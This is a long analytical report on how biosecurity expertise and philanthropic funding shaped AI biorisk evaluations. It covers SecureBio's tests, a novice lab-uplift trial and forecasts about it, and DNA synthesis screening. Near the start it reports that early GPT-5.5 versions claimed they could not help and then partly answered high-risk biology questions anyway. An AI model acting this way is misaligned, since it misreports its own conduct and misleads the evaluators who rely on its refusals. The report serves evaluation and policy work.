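Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking to early versions of GPT-5.5. The model sometimes said it could not help and then gave part of the answer anyway, so counting refusals alone would have made it look safer than it was. SecureBio saw the same pattern in its automated tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a related weakness in that model, which answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Results like these give a company something specific to fix, which a score on a knowledge test seldom does.

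Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the group's previous year, report that SecureBio also gave companies datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics to help them remove hazardous material from training data. They write that companies used this work in designing several leading models. If so, this is better evidence than any of the test scores that biosecurity expertise changed a decision, because someone had to decide which biology a model should never learn. However, Mueller and Donoughe run SecureBio's work, and they do not name the models.

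### The gap between a score and a laboratory

The main objection to these tests is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies test for biological risk. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), a blog post about their review, the companies relied mostly on three benchmarks, and the top models score near the maximum on two of them. None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone build something dangerous. Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio call the link between scores and real risk an open question and a focus of their work in 2026.

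The objection is more serious now than it was in 2024. A low score was fairly good evidence that a model could not help a novice much, since it would often have given bad advice. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice still needs equipment, materials, time and practical skill. Leading models now outscore the experts, so their scores are no longer evidence of low risk, and high scores never proved that a model was dangerous. Open Philanthropy made a similar complaint when it asked researchers to propose tests that could rule in serious risks as well as rule them out.

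There is some evidence that AI models' biology knowledge carries over to laboratory work. According to the summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, the team checked AI-written protocols in a real laboratory and confirmed that the models' abilities translated to practice. However, a beginner might still be unable to carry out a protocol that works for trained scientists.

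In September 2026 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia $3.4 million for a larger study of how well benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the team will recruit about 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related fields. It will randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or only a web search. A contractor, Signature Science, will score each protocol and then try to carry it out, without knowing which group wrote it. All the experiments will use harmless organisms or standard cell lines.

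This design can show whether an advantage on paper holds up in a laboratory, but not whether the students could have done the laboratory work themselves, because professionals will do it for them. Another trial had novices do the laboratory work. Turner's colleagues will also test whether they can remove risky knowledge from a model without making it less useful, a question more for AI researchers than for biologists.

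The Hewlett grant is about 90 times the size of the one Open Philanthropy's AI program made for the group study, and it came from a foundation outside the small circle of AI safety funders. If other foundations will pay for this kind of research, an AI funder's own biosecurity program deserves less credit for making it happen. But the study still draws on a small pool of experts. According to *SecureBio*, a set of notes on the tests behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Signature Science had already worked with SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte on some of Anthropic's virology tests.

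### Who paid for SecureBio's AI work

SecureBio's original plan, which did not include testing chatbots, was to delay the spread of dangerous biological capabilities, detect new outbreaks early and defend people against infection. In January 2024 its staff told SoGive, a group that works with donors, that they had started an AI team with SecureBio's general funds and that the work cost about $700,000 every six months, according to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*. Those funds could support the team only until March or April. After that it would have to slow down, though it relied on contractors and could start up again later.

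So the AI work began with money that donors had given for something broader. Open Philanthropy's records show which of its programs made each grant:

| Purpose of grant to SecureBio | Amount | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risks from advanced biotechnology | $1,420,937 over three years | Biosecurity |
| Pathogen early warning | $570,000 | Biosecurity |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens | $3,430,000 | Biosecurity |
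| General support (November 2024) | $4,000,000 over three years | Biosecurity |
| Group study for the virology test (March 2025) | $37,000 | AI |

Another $18,550 paid for an online dashboard of AI models' biology scores, which the records list only under global catastrophic risks.

The large general grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*, came five months before SecureBio published the virology test. It was worth about $1.33 million a year, while the AI work had been costing about $1.4 million a year. SecureBio could spend the grant wherever it was needed, and the records don't show how it divided the money. The biosecurity program could therefore have paid for anywhere from none to nearly all of the AI work in that period.

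The records show that the biosecurity program kept SecureBio running and the AI program added $37,000 for one study. This is a modest example of complementarity. The AI program could commission a useful study for so little because a team of virologists with a finished test already existed. When SecureBio began in 2022, an AI funder would have had little reason to support it, because it was working on outbreak detection and DNA screening.

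By early 2024, SecureBio had an AI team, a known budget and a shortage of money, so an AI funder with no biologists on its staff could have paid for the work. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was already recommending SecureBio. The biosecurity program was therefore probably most important before anyone knew that the expertise would be useful for AI. Its benefit also looks partly like option value, because SecureBio could move quickly into a subject that had become more urgent. But SecureBio continued its pandemic work, and its AI team later helped the outbreak detection team build a tool for sorting suspicious genetic sequences.

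These records contain no example of a biosecurity grantmaker advising an AI grantmaker, though it may well have happened. The documented transfer of expertise went from a grantee to AI companies without passing through the funder's AI team. This supports making grants to biologists more than it supports having them on the funder's staff.

SecureBio has since found other funding. In 2025 it received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, though Mueller and Donoughe do not say which program made it. It also received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it among the groups chosen to study AI agents. SecureBio licensed its tests to several AI companies and won work from the US government and the EU's AI Office. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025.

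### Other sources of biological expertise

AI companies can also find biologists without a philanthropist's help. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had PhD scientists write down procedures they had used themselves, then had 12 other experts take the resulting test. It recruited 19 more for ProtocolQA. For its newest tests, it used unpublished data from academic researchers and from Velocity Bio, which makes laboratory assays for drug discovery. It also asked 14 outside experts where to set the thresholds for these tests.

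Companies are also investing in biological defenses. OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a startup working on protection against AI-enabled bioweapons, a month after backing another biosecurity company, Valthos, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025).

Some of the companies' expertise may have come from the nonprofits. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio* lists a former co-leader of the group's AI project who moved to Anthropic. The page is weak evidence because it gives the wrong year for the $4 million grant, but such a move would be unsurprising in a small field. If it happened, philanthropy trained someone for a company that could afford to do its own training.

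Even without SecureBio, OpenAI would probably have had enough biology expertise to reach its decision about Astra. A common test would have been harder to replace. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk policies, so outsiders can compare different companies' models with each other and with the same human experts. They couldn't make these comparisons with a test that one company writes for itself. Common tests probably help companies with few biologists the most.

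SecureBio's staff told SoGive that Gryphon Scientific and the RAND Corporation had similar projects, but that SecureBio was unusual in concentrating on threats that spread exponentially. They also thought that companies hiring in-house teams would run into more internal friction. SecureBio was seeking funding at the time, so it had a reason to stress what made it different. OpenAI made one of its four tests with Gryphon, which suggests that there was a close substitute for some of SecureBio's work.

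An outside group is also freer to publish unfavorable results, so its value depends on its independence as much as on its knowledge of biology. Independence is difficult to keep when the companies pay. SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover the cost of some assessments, but its rules forbid payments that depend on the results, and companies cannot remove unfavorable findings from its reports. It also keeps some questions private so that it can check whether a model has simply learned the answers to the others. Two of its staff helped write *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about such tests.

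The OpenAI Foundation now pays for some of SecureBio's outbreak detection as well. SecureBio says that its AI team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant will not influence what it says about OpenAI's models. These are sensible precautions, but the organization as a whole still has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Money from a funder with no stake in the results would reduce that incentive, whether or not the funder has a biosecurity program.

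OpenAI's grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, shows how philanthropic funding can come before an AI company's. The initiative will look for ways to share information about AI-related biological threats across borders. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that 14 organizations shared $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each. Each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Years earlier, Open Philanthropy had given the initiative $6 million over three years to expand its biosecurity work, according to a copy of the announcement saved by Longterm Wiki. OpenAI could therefore pay for one project at an organization that already had the staff and contacts. But OpenAI chose from more than 400 applications, so it would have had other groups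 to fund.

Governments have become a third source. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies. OpenAI committed £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic committed up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

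It is hard to credit this lab to early philanthropy. Britain already had government scientists working on human and animal disease and on defense, and the lab is part of a national initiative that includes them all. The Cabinet Office compares its structure to that of the AI Security Institute, another public body. Philanthropists may have helped persuade ministers to take AI-enabled biological threats seriously, but the announcement contains no evidence of it. The government wants philanthropic money for the lab in future.

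The lab also won't replace SecureBio's AI team any time soon, because testing models is not among its first tasks. It overlaps more with SecureBio's work on outbreak detection. Most of the £300 million is credits and access to models, which are useful to scientists already at the lab, but only the public money and whatever philanthropists add can pay new scientists.

Money for this work is much less scarce than in early 2024, when SecureBio had about two months of funding left for its AI team. A shortage of qualified people is probably the bigger constraint now. There are plenty of virologists, but a good evaluator also has to understand AI models, think like an attacker and know what not to publish. SecureBio tripled its team in a year, so such people can be found or trained. The British lab will now compete with SecureBio, the AI companies and any funder that wants its own biologist to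 hire people who know both AI and biology.

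## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and the forecasts about it

*Uplift* is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. A test like SecureBio's can't measure uplift because nobody acts on the model's answers. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, measured it in a laboratory. Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them.

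### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

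The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. To keep the study safe, the researchers used a harmless virus and made the materials for the different tasks unrelated to each other. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

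Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. More people succeeded at the single tasks, so those results are more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
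|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells came closest. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have a lead that large by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference at that task was significant (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. When the researchers split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

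Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is most likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. Still, it is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do.

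### What the trial could have missed

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%). If AI had nearly doubled the number of successful novices, the trial would probably have missed it. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds was 73%.

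In some ways the participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

Biologists disagree about how far a lack of tacit laboratory knowledge would stop an attacker. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on this barrier, since the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial's results give some support to each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but only nine of the 153 participants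 completed all three core tasks.

The trial's biggest limitation now is that the AI models its participants used are several generations old. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI in a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI throughout or without it throughout. Across eight sets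 of tasks, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

That figure is an odds ratio, which here is larger than the ratio of success rates. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so correct answers were about 3.5 times as common. That ratio is a fairer comparison with the laboratory trial's 1.4, and it is still much higher.

On SecureBio's virology test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while virologists averaged about 22%. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the virologists had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start.

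The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices were evidently bad at getting the models' best answers or at recognizing them.

The laboratory trial shows signs of the same problem. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

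Bad advice was a further problem. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation found in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one part of the DNA task, done entirely on a computer, participants had to choose the right materials from a list. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

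If 56 people had the right materials and 12 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 21%, and poor technique looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 had them, the rate was 41%, and technique looks like less of an obstacle. The higher figure may overstate novices' skill, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the models' mistakes explain part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. The newer models also cope better with the poorly written questions that beginners ask. A repeat of the trial could easily find more uplift.

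As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a repeat. Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The University of Virginia study won't have beginners do the laboratory work.

The AI company Reflection has begun laboratory trials but so far has results only from a planning exercise. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used the company's Beam model and ten used another model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is strong for a study of 20 people, especially one with no group working without AI.

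Most of this evidence is about novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial with trained biologists would be harder to run, and it would need a different measure of success because many of them can already do the basic tasks.

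### What the forecasters expected

*Superforecasters* are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and most of them are generalists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, and the last column shows the second forecast divided by the first.

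| | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected AI to help more than it did, and the virologists thought beginners would succeed about five times as often as they did.

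With groups this small, the ranking is uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of their tests of one group against the rest. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents at random, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. The superforecasters were probably better at this, but a different order among another 77 people would not be very surprising.

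The institute also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. The ranking adds less evidence than it seems to, because anyone who was generally pessimistic about beginners would have done well on many of the questions.

The virologists' forecasts look better when judged by the relative effect of AI. Their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks with their statistical model. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Dividing one group median by another is crude, and in percentage points the virologists expected slightly more uplift than the superforecasters (10 against 8). But the virologists' main error was in predicting how well beginners would do without AI, rather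 than how much AI would help them.

That error is understandable. A virologist has done these tasks many times and has mostly taught students who had chosen the subject and could ask for help. The participants had neither a teacher nor a written procedure. Superforecasters may know little about growing cells, but they are used to considering how often people succeed at difficult things they haven't done before. They may also have known that experiments often find smaller effects than expected. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters usually overestimate effects in social science.

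This is a good reason to include generalists when predicting a study's results, but weak evidence that they understand biological risk better than biologists do. Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions from one noisy result, and the superforecasters still expected three times as much success in the AI group as the trial found.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined "major" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more.

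Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk, nine raised them and 30 did not change them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes are sensible, because a trial of beginners should not change anyone's forecast much on a question that also covers laboratory accidents, trained scientists and governments. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that evidence builds consensus, although some respondents may simply have moved toward the group.

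Perhaps the most useful forecasts in the survey are those that depend on the results of future trials. If a repeat in 2026 found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, the respondents' median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants completed the core tasks, it would be 1.3%. A government or company can use these numbers to decide what result would justify stronger safeguards before it has any reason to argue about the answer.

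The respondents did not expect such results soon. After learning the first trial's outcome, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back. Forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress in biology before.

### A threshold that AI had already crossed

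The Forecasting Research Institute had published a larger study of biological risk in July 2025, about a month before Active Site contacted it about the trial. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the answers of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. More than half of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had doctorates. The institute asked both groups to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then described 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the risk.

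The experts' median for the basic risk of such an epidemic was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's test. The generalists gave similar answers. Experts and generalists had disagreed sharply in a 2022 forecasting tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median estimates for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen of 3% among biological risk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The groups may have agreed more in 2025 because the questions covered a nearer date and less extreme events, though the participants were also different.

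Most respondents thought that AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. This appears to be the group study that Open Philanthropy's AI program paid for. So the generalists and the experts were both wrong by at least five years about a capability that existed before the study came out. People who are good at forecasting elections and wars have no obvious advantage in a field where their information can become obsolete within months.

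Taken literally, the study implies that the risk should have been 1.5% from then on. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed people later that year, after the result was public, the median was 0.3%. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because most of the respondents were probably different people and the second definition was slightly broader, but a fivefold rise should still have been visible. Either the later respondents did not think a test score mattered that much, or the earlier ones would not have stood by their answers to a hypothetical question once the hypothetical came true.

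Another of the 13 scenarios, in which AI let half of all non-experts make a living influenza virus, helps to explain this. The experts' median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25%, so they treated a high score on a written test as slightly more alarming than millions of people being able to make influenza. That makes sense only if the score is a sign of many other dangerous abilities. The laboratory trial later showed that it was a weak sign, since about one in 20 participants completed the core tasks even though the models they used included o3.

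The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They estimated that the risk in the 1.25% scenario would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get around safety rules and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. For the lower figure, companies also had to keep their most advanced models private, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. Together, these measures would prevent about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The estimate depends on the generous assumption that the safeguards work and that major economies have adopted them, so it is better evidence about which policies to pursue than about how safe the world would be in practice.

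### What the expertise contributed and what it changed

The trial needed biologists to design tasks that beginners could attempt safely, judge the results and later work out where the models had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues thank SecureBio staff for help with the design and operations, and a SecureBio scientist served on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count. Staff at the main AI companies also helped.

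Forecasters could not have done any of this, but they made the result easier to interpret. Without a record of what people expected, many experts would probably have said afterwards that beginners were obviously going to fail in a laboratory. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in a piece for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that recording predictions in advance gave the researchers a very useful reference point. Active Site itself approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, so the two kinds of expertise were combined without a funder arranging it.

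Righetti also linked the fields. Before the trial, he wrote *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for GovAI, a research center on AI governance. The report turned capability test results into estimates of risk. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the forecasting institute for help with a survey, and also thanks SecureBio scientists and three of the people who later ran the trial. In a field this small, one person who can talk to biologists, forecasters and AI companies may do more to combine their knowledge than two teams at the same foundation.

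Decisions that the trial changed are harder to find. Righetti reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk and that researchers now have a baseline for beginners' ability, but does not name a company or government that changed a safeguard. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "High" biological safeguards seven months after the trial came out. That was probably right, since the trial tested much older models and could not rule out that AI help doubled the success rate.

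Smaller and cheaper studies seem to have had more influence. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2.53-fold improvement with that model and a 1.70-fold improvement with Claude Sonnet 4. These trials had only eight to ten participants and did not test whether any plan would work, but Anthropic had the results when it had to decide. The Active Site results came out nine months after Opus 4, and four new leading models appeared while that trial was running.

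Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies carry out on each model. Companies would develop safeguards before a trial showed that they were needed, and tighten them if one did. This works only if a company can still restrict a model after the trial, which it can't do once it has published the model for anyone to download.

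The Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the biosecurity grantmaker Sentinel Bio paid for the trial. The forum represents companies whose models the researchers were testing, and a finding of little uplift suits those companies. However, the researchers registered their main analysis in advance, an independent statistician assigned the participants, and the funders had no authority over the design.

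The researchers did consult the funders about parts of the study. Sentinel Bio and the forum each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorized publication. This is better evidence of complementarity than anything in SecureBio's grant records, because a biosecurity funder both paid for a study of AI risk and had its staff take part. But Sentinel Bio did this without being part of an AI funder. An AI funder could have gotten the same benefit by paying part of the cost and relying on Sentinel Bio's judgment.

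That cost was $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that SecureBio's virology test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another widely used set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A repeat would be a small expense for Coefficient Giving, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Righetti thinks people are scarcer than money, especially people who can run such a complicated operation. Four such people took more than a year to set up the first trial.

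## DNA synthesis screening: a biosecurity measure that became an AI safeguard

Laboratories usually order custom DNA or RNA from a company. In *synthesis screening*, the company checks each order, and the person placing it, before shipping. Companies and officials developed screening well before chatbots, and philanthropists first paid for it to prevent pandemics. Governments now treat it as protection against the misuse of AI. It isn't obvious whether this later value for AI safety counts as complementarity, option value or neither.

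### How screening works

The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA, for example by looking at their employer and publications. It reports orders that still look suspicious and keeps records so investigators can trace an order later.

Checking sequences is cheap and can be done with free software, but checking customers takes more work. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a human check could add 7% to 20% to its price, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

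According to the same guide, almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA. Only about 200 companies make it in gene-length pieces, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. A few governments could therefore cover most of the market.

The main attraction of screening for an AI funder is that it works whichever model a person has used. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone can turn to another company's model, or download one and remove its protections. They would still need to obtain the DNA, which Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality." The experts who thought a package of safeguards could remove most of the added risk from AI included mandatory screening in that package.

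Screening does not stop people who already have a live pathogen, and it is harder to apply to short pieces of DNA and to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. AI protein design also exposed weaknesses in screening software. Researchers and companies worked together to repair them and reported the work in Science in October 2025.

The biggest gap is that many suppliers don't screen, or screen badly. Sentinel Bio's staff modeled an attacker who tries one supplier after another and found that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes little difference. Protection improves quickly only above 50% to 60%, and they aim for 80%. They argue that full coverage is unnecessary if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, and compare this to hidden transmitters that reduced car theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The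 comparison is a little awkward, because coverage that low would achieve almost nothing in their model.

### Guidance before chatbots

The US government published its first screening guidance as a notice in November 2009, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), citing concern that people with ill intent might exploit commercial DNA synthesis. It released the guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice. Companies turned it into industry standards, which they updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

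Many of the leading suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen. It had 40 members from 10 countries in June 2025 (Diggans, 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). Even if all 40 make gene-length DNA, they are only about a fifth of the companies that do. Screening costs money and mostly benefits other people, so a company that skips it can charge less.

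NTI tried to make screening easier for everyone. In 2019 it hosted a meeting on new international ways to prevent biological catastrophes, and around then it began developing what became the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). NTI launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent organization based in Geneva that would focus first on DNA synthesis. The Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* dates the release of IBBIS's screening software, the Common Mechanism, to May 2024. The software is free, and anyone can inspect its code.

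NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* lists falling technical barriers in biology, weak government oversight, and the spread of risky pathogen research after COVID-19 as reasons for creating IBBIS, but does not list AI as one.

### Who paid

The main philanthropic money came from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
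|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | iGEM Foundation | $520,000 over three years | Safety and security in synthetic biology |
| October 2017 | NTI | $6,000,000 over three years | Expanding its biosecurity program |
| 2018 | iGEM Foundation | $420,000 over two years | Safety and security in synthetic biology |
| February 2020 | NTI | $8,000,000 over three years | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| December 2021 | NTI | $1,250,000 over two years | Reducing catastrophic biological risks |
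| 2023 | NTI | $7,831,500 over three years | The same, including safeguards for gene synthesis |

Together with another $500,000 for work on COVID-19, these grants to NTI total about $23.6 million, not counting a grant in November 2018. Open Philanthropy mentions gene synthesis only in its description of the 2023 grant, so most of the money may have funded other work. One of the smaller, more specific grants gave the MIT Media Lab and its partners $890,000 over three years to research secure ways to screen DNA orders.

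*Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for the 2017 grant without mentioning AI or DNA screening. The funder admired NTI's record on nuclear security, trusted the head of its biosecurity program, and thought few others were working to prevent biological catastrophes. It expected the money to pay for work in China, on disease surveillance and on international norms for biology that could be misused. The work on norms is close to what IBBIS now does.

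Open Philanthropy also thought NTI was unlikely to get much general support for its biosecurity work from anyone else. By the time IBBIS launched, funders were more interested. Founders Pledge gave IBBIS $3 million to get started, according to Longterm Wiki. Sentinel Bio, which was a new fund in June 2024, now has a DNA security program.

Several people have been involved in these grants as both funders and grantees. Jaime Yassif, the program officer who investigated the 2017 grant, had become a vice president of NTI by 2021 and helped launch IBBIS. Piers Millett, who led the safety work that Open Philanthropy funded at iGEM, became the first director of IBBIS. In November 2026 Sentinel Bio hired Tessa Alexanian, who had built the Common Mechanism. The early grants kept a small group of specialists working on the subject, though the funder lost its own specialist when Yassif left.

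### How AI policy took it up

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the White House to act on screening, which led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The White House presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI. It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains that these suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data. Suppliers only had to attest that they met these requirements, and nobody verified that they did.

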